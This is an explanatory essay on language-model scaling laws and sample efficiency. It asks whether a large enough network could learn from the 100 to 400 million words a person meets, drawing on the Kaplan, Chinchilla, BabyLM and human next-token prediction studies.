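# Could a Large Enough Neural Network Learn from as Few Words as a Person?

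## The finding that larger models need fewer tokens

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it processes a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and adjusts its internal settings to make the one that actually came next slightly more likely. Training the models behind today's chatbots takes billions of these adjustments and far more text than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Since 2020, researchers have had good evidence that a larger model usually needs less text than a smaller one to reach the same accuracy. If that trend continued far enough, some network would be large enough to learn from about as many words as a person encounters while growing up.

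### Parameters, tokens and loss

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they act as weights on the signals passing through it. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. Text enters the network as tokens, each a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. English prose averages about 1.3 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens in training.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The model's error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average error over a long stretch of text, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, while one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the model is on average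 about as uncertain as somebody choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, but only when models are compared on the same text, split into tokens the same way, since some text is harder to predict.

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because nobody can predict with certainty the name of a stranger's dog or the next digit of a telephone number. The loss that would remain even with the best possible model is called the irreducible loss, E. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from how the loss flattens out as models improve.

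A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of model size, tokens or computing power. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every doubling of a quantity reduces the loss (or the part of it above E) by the same percentage. These laws may not hold far outside the runs they were fitted to, which is the main reason the question about human-sized corpora is hard to answer.

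### The learning curves of 2020

The original evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained many Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without it. The training data came from WebText2, a collection of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least three points from other users. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which the researchers set aside 660 million for testing.

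In most runs, the network trained on 250,000 batches of about half a million tokens each, updating its parameters after every batch. A full run used about 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the corpus, so the token counts in these comparisons include repeats. All models were tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way, so their losses are directly comparable.

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the test loss of models with about a thousand to about a billion parameters against the number of tokens each had processed. The small models' loss fell slowly and then leveled off, while the large models' loss fell faster and ended lower. When several models reached the same loss, the larger ones had processed fewer tokens to get there.

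In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues quantify the same observation by comparing how many tokens models of different sizes needed to reach several fixed values of the loss. The count depends partly on batch size, because large batches reach a given loss in fewer corrections than small ones but use more examples. To compare the models fairly, they therefore estimated the fewest tokens each would need if it trained in very small batches. On that measure, sample efficiency improved almost a hundredfold between the smallest model that can reach the loss at all and a very large one.

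Learning curves on a large corpus don't show what happens when text runs out. To test this, the researchers also trained models on subsets of WebText2 as small as 22 million tokens, stopping each run once the test loss no longer improved. Larger models again learned more from the same subset, up to a point. On the smaller subsets, extra size stopped helping and the models began to overfit, meaning they fitted the training text at the expense of text they had not seen. So the almost hundredfold figure comes from conditions where fresh or nearly fresh text was plentiful, whereas a person's lifetime supply of words is a small fixed corpus.

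### Fewer tokens is not the same as less computation

The learning curves show how many tokens a model needs, not how much arithmetic, and a good deal of the dispute about large models comes from confusing the two. A model is sample-efficient if it reaches a given loss with few tokens, and compute-efficient if it reaches that loss with few arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model ten times larger that needs a fifth of the tokens is therefore five times more sample-efficient, but it takes twice as many operations to train.

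Up to a certain size, larger models need both fewer tokens and less computation to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared the usual practice of the time, training a fairly small model until it had almost stopped improving, with training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping much earlier, at the same loss. By their fitted curves, the larger model needs 7.7 times fewer corrections to its weights and 65 per cent less computation. Beyond the most compute-efficient size, larger models still save tokens but need more computation, which makes them a poor choice when computation is the limiting resource. For example, a model 2.2 times that size needs 45 per cent fewer corrections but 20 per cent more computation.

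The finding that larger models need fewer tokens still holds under a well-known revision of the 2020 results. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a growing computing budget should go mostly into size. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice the data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a different formula, the Chinchilla law, and found that size and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replications have come close to that ratio. The revision changed the advice on how to spend a fixed budget, but under the Chinchilla law a larger model still reaches the same loss on fewer tokens. Anyone with spare computation and little text should therefore still build a larger model than the budget rule recommends. How much larger,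 and how much text it would save, depends on the exact form of the law.

### The same pattern in images

The effect might have been specific to text. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google Research (2021) looked for it in networks that classify pictures. Their models cut an image into small square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The models had between five million and two billion parameters, and the largest training set held three billion images with rough, automatically produced labels.

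After this first stage of training, the researchers used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, to test what the network had learned. In the 10-shot test, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ten labelled pictures per category. A very small model called Ti/16 needed to see nearly 100 times more training images than the much larger L/16 to do equally well on this test. In the other test, they fine-tuned the whole network, continuing its training on the full ImageNet set, and Ti/16 then needed about 20 times more images than L/16.

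Both tests used the same two networks. Zhai and colleagues do not say why the factor fell by so much, but plausibly fine-tuning let the small network learn from ImageNet some of what it had missed earlier, which it could not do when frozen. Anyone who quotes "a hundred times" from this work should say which test they mean.

In the image experiments too, a small dataset limited what a large network could learn. When L/16 trained on 30 million images, its 10-shot error never fell below 27 per cent, however long it trained. With larger sets it reached 19 per cent. Ti/16's curves overlapped whatever the size of the training set, because the network was too small to use the extra images. Zhai and colleagues counted images seen, including repeats, so the hundredfold figure measures how quickly a large network learns when it has plenty of images. It does not show that the network could have learned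 as much from a dataset a hundred times smaller.

### Why no single factor exists

How many times fewer tokens a large model needs depends on the smaller model it is compared with, and the ratio can take almost any value. The large model in the Kaplan comparison is 2.2 times the compute-efficient size. It needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens than the compute-efficient model, and about 14 times fewer than the model that trains until it has almost stopped improving. By the same fitted curves, a model smaller than about 29 per cent of the compute-efficient size never reaches the same loss, so the saving relative to that model is infinite.

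More recent work estimates a similar trade-off, with different numbers. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras built Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used the Chinchilla law, with constants from the replications, to calculate how small they could make a model without increasing its loss. By their calculation, a model with 62 per cent fewer parameters than the compute-optimal one can match its loss with 67 per cent more computation. That implies about 4.4 times as many tokens, so the compute-optimal model, which is 2.6 times as large, needs less than a quarter of the text. Doubling the computation again would let them shrink the model only slightly further. These figures come from a fitted law. The team used them as a guide for choosing Celerity's training lengths and did not set out to test them.

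The table compares the two calculations. In each, the compute-optimal model is set to 1, and every model with a token figure reaches the same loss as that model. The rows for models that never reach that loss, and the token figures for Celerity, follow by arithmetic from the published fits.

| Fit | Model size | Tokens needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
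| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.37 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | below about 0.29 | never reaches the loss | – |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.38 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.27 | about 12 | 3.3 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | below about 0.14 | never reaches the loss | – |

The choice of target loss matters for the same reason. Every model has a floor, the loss it would approach on unlimited text, and a smaller model has a higher floor. At an easy target, well above both floors, two models may need fairly similar amounts of text. As the target approaches the smaller model's floor, that model's loss curve flattens and the number of tokens it needs rises steeply, while the larger model's count grows only moderately. The ratio between the two counts can therefore go from modest to enormous with no change in either network. Kaplan and colleagues got their factor of almost 100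 by starting from the smallest model that could reach the target loss, which is the comparison that most favors larger models.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by dividing a large model's advantage into two parts. The part "learnable via data scaling" is what a smaller model could also learn if it got more text, and the part "learnable via model scaling" is what it could not learn even from an infinite amount. Strictly speaking, only the first part is an advantage in sample efficiency. A token-saving factor makes sense where the smaller model can eventually match the larger one, but a factor that rises sharply near the floor mostly means that the smaller model has run out of capacity.

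They also propose an explanation for what the extra parameters do. The researchers trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of artificial tasks that the text would not otherwise contain. One task was to compare two arbitrary symbols according to a hidden ranking, and another was a form of clock arithmetic. The researchers varied the frequency of the examples from roughly a thousand in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed. They also got held-out examples right, so they had learned the rule rather than just memorizing examples.

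On this account, small models learn less from rare examples because they forget them. A rare example shifts the parameters in a useful direction, but a small network also uses those parameters for common patterns, and the next few batches of ordinary text undo the shift before another rare example appears. A larger network has enough capacity to keep the change and build on it. Consistent with this, the models learned the task less well when the researchers delivered the same number of examples in clumps with long gaps between them. The evidence is limited because the injected tasks were artificial and Huang and colleagues did not test models beyond 4 billion parameters. They present the account as a complement to sample efficiency rather than a replacement for it. Still, it gives a concrete reason why size might help a learner that encounters most things only a few times.

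A comparison of model sizes also has to hold the training method fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports experiments with 200 million tokens, which is within the range of what a person hears and reads. A standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to match a version with better-tuned regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), and 5.17 times as much to match a fuller recipe that the paper calls joint scaling. Those gains came from changes to the training method as well as from larger models. If the experimenters had compared a badly trained small model with a well-trained large one, they could have mistakenly credited the whole difference to size.

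Still, the direction of the effect is about as well established as anything in the study of language models. It appears in text and in images, and in both the 2020 and the 2022 fits. How far it goes remains uncertain. Bergsma and colleagues quote a figure of up to 9 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3.2 models. A person meets perhaps 100 to 300 million words while growing up, or about 130 to 400 million tokens, which is between 20,000 and 70,000 times less. The biggest savings in the experiments are around a hundredfold, and they come from comparisons with very small models.

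## Counting a person's words and choosing the performance to match

The network's required size depends on how many tokens it may train on and what performance it has to reach. Researchers know how many words a person encounters to within a factor of a few. They disagree much more about what performance would count as human.

### What children hear and read

Most recent counts come from a small recorder that a child carries all day and software that estimates how many words adults speak nearby. For *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (2017), Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between two months and four years old. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives their result as about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million over the first four years. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports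 a mean of 17,267 adult words a day around 84 two-year-olds, but homes ranged from 4,228 to 34,418. At those rates, a child would hear 1.5 million words a year in the quietest home and 12.6 million in the most talkative.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for the words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million. The oldest comes from Hart and Risley, who recorded an hour a month in each of 42 families and scaled up, which required assumptions. To convert between words and hours of speech in several such studies, Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that an infant is awake nine hours a day and that a word lasts 400 milliseconds. He advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

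The figure of 100 million words comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest started in 2023 in which teams train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. The organizers' paper, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), takes a rate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, from the Gilkerson recordings. Over twelve years, that rate gives 24 to 84 million words, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. The estimate therefore applies a rate measured before the age of four to all of childhood and makes no separate allowance for reading.

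Reading can add a lot to the words a person hears. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated rough bounds on a person's total by age 20. For the upper bound he took a million words of speech a month, which gives 60 million by age five and more than 200 million by 20. He then added two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, for the 10 to 15 years after a person learns to read, and arrived at about 400 million words. Frank assumed this amount of reading rather than measuring it, and at 250 words a minute it would take 13 to 20 hours a week. For the lower bound he took a home with little talk, where a child hears about 100,000 words a month and, without reading, reaches only 30 million by age 20. Such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

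A generous round figure between these is 300 million words, or 50,000 a day for 6,000 days, which is a little over 16 years. At Dupoux's 400 milliseconds a word, that would be more than five and a half hours of unbroken speech a day from birth. None of the 84 two-year-olds heard that much, although a teenager with school, books and a phone might. Overestimating the human budget makes the large network's task easier by giving it more text. The budget is therefore about 130 to 400 million tokens.

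### Why published gaps differ a hundredfold

Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between children and language models at three or four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Frank put it at up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the ratio depends on which person and model are compared.

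Training sets have grown a great deal. Frank used figures of about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and a trillion for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the training set of Meta's Llama 3 as 15 trillion words. Developers usually count tokens, so the number of words is probably nearer 12 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but both *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) and Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, describe training on trillions of words as typical.

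The table divides each model's training tokens by a person's, at 1.3 tokens per word and treating Llama 3's 15 trillion as tokens.

| Person | Words met | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion tokens) | Chinchilla (1 trillion) | Llama 3 (15 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a home with little talk | 6 million | 64,000 | 130,000 | 1.9 million |
| BabyLM figure, about age 12 | 100 million | 3,800 | 7,700 | 115,000 |
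| Generous figure, age 16 | 300 million | 1,300 | 2,600 | 38,000 |
| Heavy reader, age 20 | 400 million | 960 | 1,900 | 29,000 |

Comparing a well-read adult with a model from 2020 gives a thousandfold gap in the number of words. Comparing a teenager with a model on the scale of Llama 3 gives a factor between 38,000 and 115,000.

### Whether the senses close the gap

Some argue that comparing word counts is meaningless because people also see, hear and touch. They add up the raw signal from the senses over a lifetime and find that a person takes in about as much data as a language model, or more. The arithmetic supports this. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so 15 trillion tokens come to about 240 trillion bits. Someone awake 16 hours a day has about 350 million waking seconds in 6,000 days. To match the model, the senses would only have to deliver about 700,000 bits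 a second, roughly the rate of low-quality video, and the eyes take in far more detail than that. On this count, children have had plenty of training data and their sample efficiency needs no special explanation.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the raw rate means very little because the signal is so redundant. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next. He argues that attempts to measure the information in images, video or sound usually yield the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models learn such data easily. He adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which would be impossible if sensory bandwidth were so important.

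The point about redundancy is strong, but it reduces the amount of sensory data rather than eliminating it. If a scene is worth 500 tokens and a person meets a new one every ten waking seconds, they take in about 17 billion tokens by age 16. That is still almost 900 times less than Llama 3's training set, but about 45 times more than the generous estimate of a person's words. The result depends almost entirely on how often a scene counts as new, and there is no agreed way to decide that. The observation about disability is weaker. Gwern cites no evidence for it at that point, and a blind person still has hearing, touch and a body that moves through the world. The observation is therefore a stronger argument against vision being decisive than against the senses as a whole being decisive.

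A better test is to train networks on images as well as text and see whether they learn faster. Gwern interprets that work as showing that adding images has not greatly changed the scaling-law exponents, which determine how quickly loss falls as data grows.

Another version of the argument does not depend on bandwidth. Frank (2023) points out that the senses connect words to the things they stand for. Oh and Linzen give the example of bananas, which most people know are yellow because they have seen some, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn the color from sentences. A person may therefore need fewer words because other experience has already taught them part of what they would otherwise have to learn from words, an effect for which no existing scaling law has a term.

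### What evolution and conversation might contribute

Another explanation is that people don't start from nothing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this explanation in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He accepted that models are less sample-efficient than people, because they train on trillions of tokens and people never meet trillions of words. But a language model begins as random weights, while a brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei therefore placed pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns to predict text, somewhere between human evolution and one person's learning. He also guessed that the puzzle may not matter, since a trained model adapts very well to new material in its context, the text it can use while answering.

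Patel was not fully persuaded. He asked why companies were spending so much on practice environments that teach models one piece of software at a time, if pre-training plays the role of evolution and the finished model then learns quickly on the job. Amodei answered that those environments, like pre-training, were meant to produce broad generalization, and that nobody was trying to cover every skill.

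Frank mentions the view that infants are born with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events, and the alternative that the brain's structure makes them acquire it very quickly. Either could greatly reduce the number of words a child needs. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, considers that far too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it. So evolution may well have prepared children to learn speech, but it can't have given them knowledge of spelling, or of the history and celebrity gossip in a web corpus.

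Gwern doubts that humans have any special wiring, since the search for major new human mutations has failed and the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain. That is a fair objection to a uniquely human learning mechanism, but not to core knowledge of objects and agents that people might share with other primates. If Amodei is right, a randomly initialized network with 400 million tokens has to learn what a child learns without the child's head start, and no one has estimated how many tokens that head start is worth.

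Children also learn through conversation. Frank notes that adults simplify some of what they say to children and that children take part in the exchange, while a model trains on text from sources it cannot question. *Growing Up in a Digital World* counted an average of 829 exchanges a day between child and adult. In theory, a learner who can choose what to ask about needs far fewer examples than one who cannot. Gwern accepts the theory but doubts that children choose well, since they watch the same video hundreds of times and he spent weeks making a video-game character jump into a pit because he liked the noise.

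Averaging over childhood also hides that older children learn more than babies do from each word they hear. In his 2026 paper, Frank used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say, for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modeled learning a word as filling a bucket a little each time the child hears it, and estimated an exponent, κ, for how fast the filling speeds up with age. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by 2 to the power κ. If κ is 1, every hearing counts the same and the odds only double. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

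He then trained GPT-2 models, a design from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ stayed around 1, meaning that each doubling of the data removed the same share of the remaining reducible loss, while children's returns kept rising. Frank suggests that children may accelerate because their memory and processing speed mature and because they use the language they already have to work out the rest. His evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports and covers only the first three years. GPT-2 is also small by current standards, so the experiment does not settle whether a much larger network would accelerate. But if acceleration separates children from networks, a scaling law fitted to networks that don't accelerate will not describe a child at any parameter count.

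### People against small models at predicting text

The most convenient target for a scaling law would be a person's own loss on the same text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this loss in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. In their first experiment, 60 people played a guessing game for 30 dollars an hour. Each saw the beginning of a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. The game then showed the correct token, and the player guessed the one after it.

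People were right on 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. An earlier post by the same team, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives GPT-3's score as 49 per cent and puts one player ahead of a different model with 125 million parameters. The exact margins therefore depend on the version, but the general result is the same in both.

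Some of the difference comes from the format, because players had never studied how the models split text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, though this filter may have favored people by removing rare proper names. The choice of text also matters. In an earlier experiment they cite, Goldstein and colleagues used a podcast transcript, and a group of 50 people scored 28 per cent while GPT-2 scored 36 per cent.

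Guessing the likeliest token is still not the same as having a low loss, which depends on the probability given to the right one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word of a passage. So in the second experiment 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, and stated how likely it was that a given one was real. Such answers are enough in principle, because probabilities add up to 1. If p(y) is a person's probability for the true token y, then

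p(y) = 1 / Σₓ [p(x) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives one of the ratios in the sum. Shlegeris and colleagues collected 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages, used the small model to choose likely candidates, and weighted the answers to correct for that choice. People came out worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. According to the earlier post, they did worse even than a two-layer toy model.

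This second result is less reliable. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and it gives worse scores to people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage, as most people are. Players could only choose among 11 values between 1 and 99 per cent, and some did not understand the scoring. Those problems make people look worse than they are. Sampling only a few candidates makes them look better, and in the team's tests on models it understated the loss by up to half a bit, or 0.35 nats.

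Other estimates of human loss vary widely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran a similar game in 1950 with two people and a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In the earlier post, the team converts his range to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so this is a loss of about 1.9 to 4.1 nats. On a different text collection, Shlegeris and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29 for GPT-Neo-125M and 12 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Both models fall within Shannon's range, though the texts are not comparable. A widely repeated claim gave a perplexity per word of 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would mean that people outperform a model with 175 billion parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues reject it because the figure of 12 came from extrapolating a curve far beyond the weak models it was fitted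 to. In their own result, the model that matches a person is more than a thousand times smaller than that claim implied.

### Whether the brain predicts better than its owner

A commenter on the team's post raises a more basic objection. The commenter argues that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to hear or read, and that the game measures only how well people can report those predictions through an unfamiliar task. By the same argument, GPT-3 would also do badly if an engineer connected it to a robot body and had it use the same website. Another commenter replies that this would excuse people from any contest with a machine, including Go. The first answers that Go players have trained for years, whereas the people in the experiment had practiced for a few hours at most.

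Reading times can avoid the problem, because people slow down at words they did not expect and don't have to report anything. Oh and Linzen compare the probabilities that language models give to each word with how long people spend reading it, measured by key presses or eye movements. Until about 2022, models that predicted words better also matched readers more closely, but the relationship has since reversed. The newest models give high probabilities to words that readers evidently did not expect, such as the name of the town where Elvis Presley was born. Oh and Linzen cite earlier work by Oh and Schuler that found the best match at about two billion training tokens, or 5 to 15 times the human amount.

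Oh and Linzen describe some of their evidence as preliminary, and reading speed depends on more than prediction. But the reading-speed evidence supports the same main conclusion as the guessing game and avoids the game's worst flaw. Judged on loss alone, a model of around a hundred million parameters may already match a person. It was trained on far more text than a person encounters, so the experiments don't show that it could match a person after training on 400 million tokens, but they give no reason to think that reaching the target requires an enormous network.

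### Why matching human loss is too easy

GPT-2 predicts text better than the people in these experiments but writes much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues' explanation is that a predictor has to assign the right probability to every way a passage might continue, accounting for the author's habits of phrasing, while a writer needs only one sensible continuation. Much of what lowers a model's loss doesn't help it with any other task.

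Averaging the loss over all tokens makes this worse. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on following an argument or doing a sum, and that a model improves from giving the right answer a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.9. The model now usually succeeds on those tokens where it used to fail, but its average loss falls by only 0.022 nats. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount. A person might predict the few tokens that matter much better than a model does and all the others worse, and the average loss would not show it.

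Grammar is an alternative target, and at least it is something people are good at. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes the standard test, BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as with "the keys on the table are rusty" and "the keys on the table is rusty". A model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The test is a fair match for what children achieve early, but it is a low bar, because a network can get every pair right without knowing what a key is for. On the BabyLM contest's tests, the best early entries, trained on at most 100 million words, already beat some models trained on trillions, so grammar does not require a gigantic network either.

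Most people who ask about human data efficiency are thinking of broader abilities, such as answering questions, picking up a new game, doing arithmetic, or writing a letter that makes sense. Saldaña Ulloa draws on a distinction between formal competence, which is command of the patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to do things in the world. Language models are strong in formal competence but less consistent in functional competence. Their functional competence is also hard to compare with children's, because researchers usually give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. Frank thinks this difference in testing may explain much of the apparent gap, although he expects some of it to remain when both take the same tests.

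Using broad competence in a scaling law requires converting it to a loss, and there is no agreed way to do that. One commenter on the earlier post suggests testing people on a wide range of language tasks, finding models with the same scores and using their loss. That works only if people and models get their scores in the same way, which other commenters dispute. People are better at mathematics than GPT-3, for example, but probably not because they are better at predicting web pages. Matthew Barnett proposes using the loss at which a judge can no longer tell a model's long passages from human writing. The team replies that this measures the quality of generated text, which they had not set out to compare.

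A conversion worked out on one body of text may also not hold on another. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, was trained mostly on fiction, as he remembered it, and that doing better on such text did not carry over well to other tasks. The models began to generalize broadly only with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the web. A child's hundred million words are also a narrow sample, with a lot of talk about dinner and shoes, so the same drop in loss might bring less competence on those words than on web text.

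The practical solution is to set the target at the loss of a model that people already regard as competent, and estimate how large a network would have to be to reach it when trained on 130 to 400 million tokens. No person could meet this target, because such a model predicts text better than people do. The estimated size may therefore be larger than human-like competence requires.

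## Solving the scaling laws for model size

DeepMind's Chinchilla is a convenient target because its developers published its size, the amount of its training data and a formula that predicts its loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.6 per cent right, against 34.5 per cent for the average human rater and 89.8 per cent for experts. Newer models do much better, but Chinchilla is still competent. Its training set was 3,500 times the top of the human token budget and nearly 11,000 times the bottom. To learn as much from a human-sized corpus, a network would need to reduce its data use by a similar factor, and if training stays the same, that reduction has to come from making the network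 larger.

### A straight line to 10²¹ parameters

The quickest estimate extends the 2020 learning curves, which covered models from about 10³ to 10⁹ parameters. The largest token saving in the same paper was almost a hundredfold. If a millionfold increase in size reduces the tokens needed a hundredfold, each further tenfold saving would take a thousandfold increase in size. Another 10,000-fold saving is four tenfold steps, so the network would need 10¹² times as many parameters, or 10²¹ in total.

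But the figure of six orders of magnitude is wrong, because the almost hundredfold saving starts from the smallest model able to reach a fixed loss, which usually has far more than a thousand parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model of size N trained on plenty of text, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is 8.8 × 10¹³. By that formula, a loss of 5 nats takes at least 56,000 parameters and a loss of 3 takes at least 46 million. A billion-parameter model is only about 20 times larger than the smallest model that can reach a loss of 3. If the hundredfold saving applied over that range, a straight line would put the next 10,000-fold saving at only a few hundred billion parameters. Changing where the line begins therefore moves the answer by more than nine orders of magnitude.

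The savings don't follow a straight line in any case. For training on fresh text, the same researchers fitted the learning curves with

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S,

where S is the number of corrections to the weights, α_N is 0.077 and α_S is 0.76. They used it to work out how many corrections a model of any size needs to match the most compute-efficient model at the same loss. In their account the best batch size depends only on the loss, so the ratio of corrections is also the ratio of tokens. By this formula, a model ten times the compute-efficient size needs 3.5 times fewer tokens, and one a thousand times that size needs 8.5 times fewer. Twelve orders of magnitude bring the saving to 20, and an infinitely large model reaches 23.

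Kaplan and colleagues warn against trusting this equation for very large models, because such models would stop training early, when the equation fails. The figure of 23 is therefore only a rough indication. But the flattening follows from the form of the equation. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving more training as the only way to reduce the loss.

### The Kaplan law and its token floor

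The learning-curve formula assumes an unlimited supply of text. For a fixed corpus the relevant equation is the Kaplan law proper:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here D is the size of the dataset. The model may train on it several times, and training stops when the loss on unseen text no longer improves. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. The first term inside the brackets is the error due to limited model size, and the second is the error due to limited data.

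If N goes to infinity, the size term vanishes and the loss becomes

L(∞, D) = (D_c/D)^α_D.

With 400 million tokens, D_c/D is 45,000, and 45,000 to the power 0.103 is 3.01. According to this law, no network trained on that much text, however large, can get its loss below about 3.0 nats. With 130 million tokens, the limit is about 3.4 nats.

A model gets close to the limit at a modest size. On 400 million tokens, the law gives a loss of 3.41 for 10 million parameters, 3.13 for 100 million and 3.04 for a billion. Growing the model from a billion parameters to infinity would lower the loss by less than 0.03 nats, which is close to the variation of roughly 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

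The same equation, solved for D, gives the smallest dataset that can reach a chosen loss:

D_floor = D_c / L^(1/α_D)

The law predicts a loss of 2.31 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the 2020 experiments, trained on 22 billion tokens. The token floor for that loss, meaning the number of tokens an infinitely large network would need to reach it, is about 5.3 billion. That is about a quarter as many tokens, but still 13 times the upper human budget, to match a model that is small by current standards.

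The researchers built a floor into the equation by requiring that, for a fixed dataset, the loss approach a limit set by the dataset as the model grows. They reasoned that no model can be expected to learn everything about a language from a finite sample, which is hard to dispute but doesn't determine how high the floor is. They relied on measurements of one large network, with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of the corpus, to estimate its height. A separate fit to those runs gives 3.07 nats on 400 million tokens, nearly the same as the full law. The experiments therefore support a loss of about 3 nats for a network of that size, but the claim that a network a million times larger would do hardly any better comes from the equation.

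### Where the 2020 trends contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own trends could not all continue. In one trend, which assumes that each model is trained as efficiently as possible, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Most of the extra computation goes into making the model larger, so the number of training tokens grows by a factor of only about 1.8, even if no text is repeated.

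The law for limited data requires more text than that. To limit overfitting as the model grows, the dataset has to grow as N^0.74, or about 3.5 times for every tenfold increase in computation. If it grows only 1.8 times, the best loss the data allow falls by 6 or 7 per cent. The loss predicted by the compute-efficient trend therefore falls faster than this limit, and must eventually drop below what any model could reach from the text it has read.

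The paper puts the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days of computation, with around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The researchers call these numbers highly uncertain and say they could be off by a factor of ten either way. Solving for the crossing with the paper's rounded constants gives about 100,000 petaflop-days, at the edge of that range. The two curves meet at a very shallow angle, so small changes from rounding move the crossing a long way.

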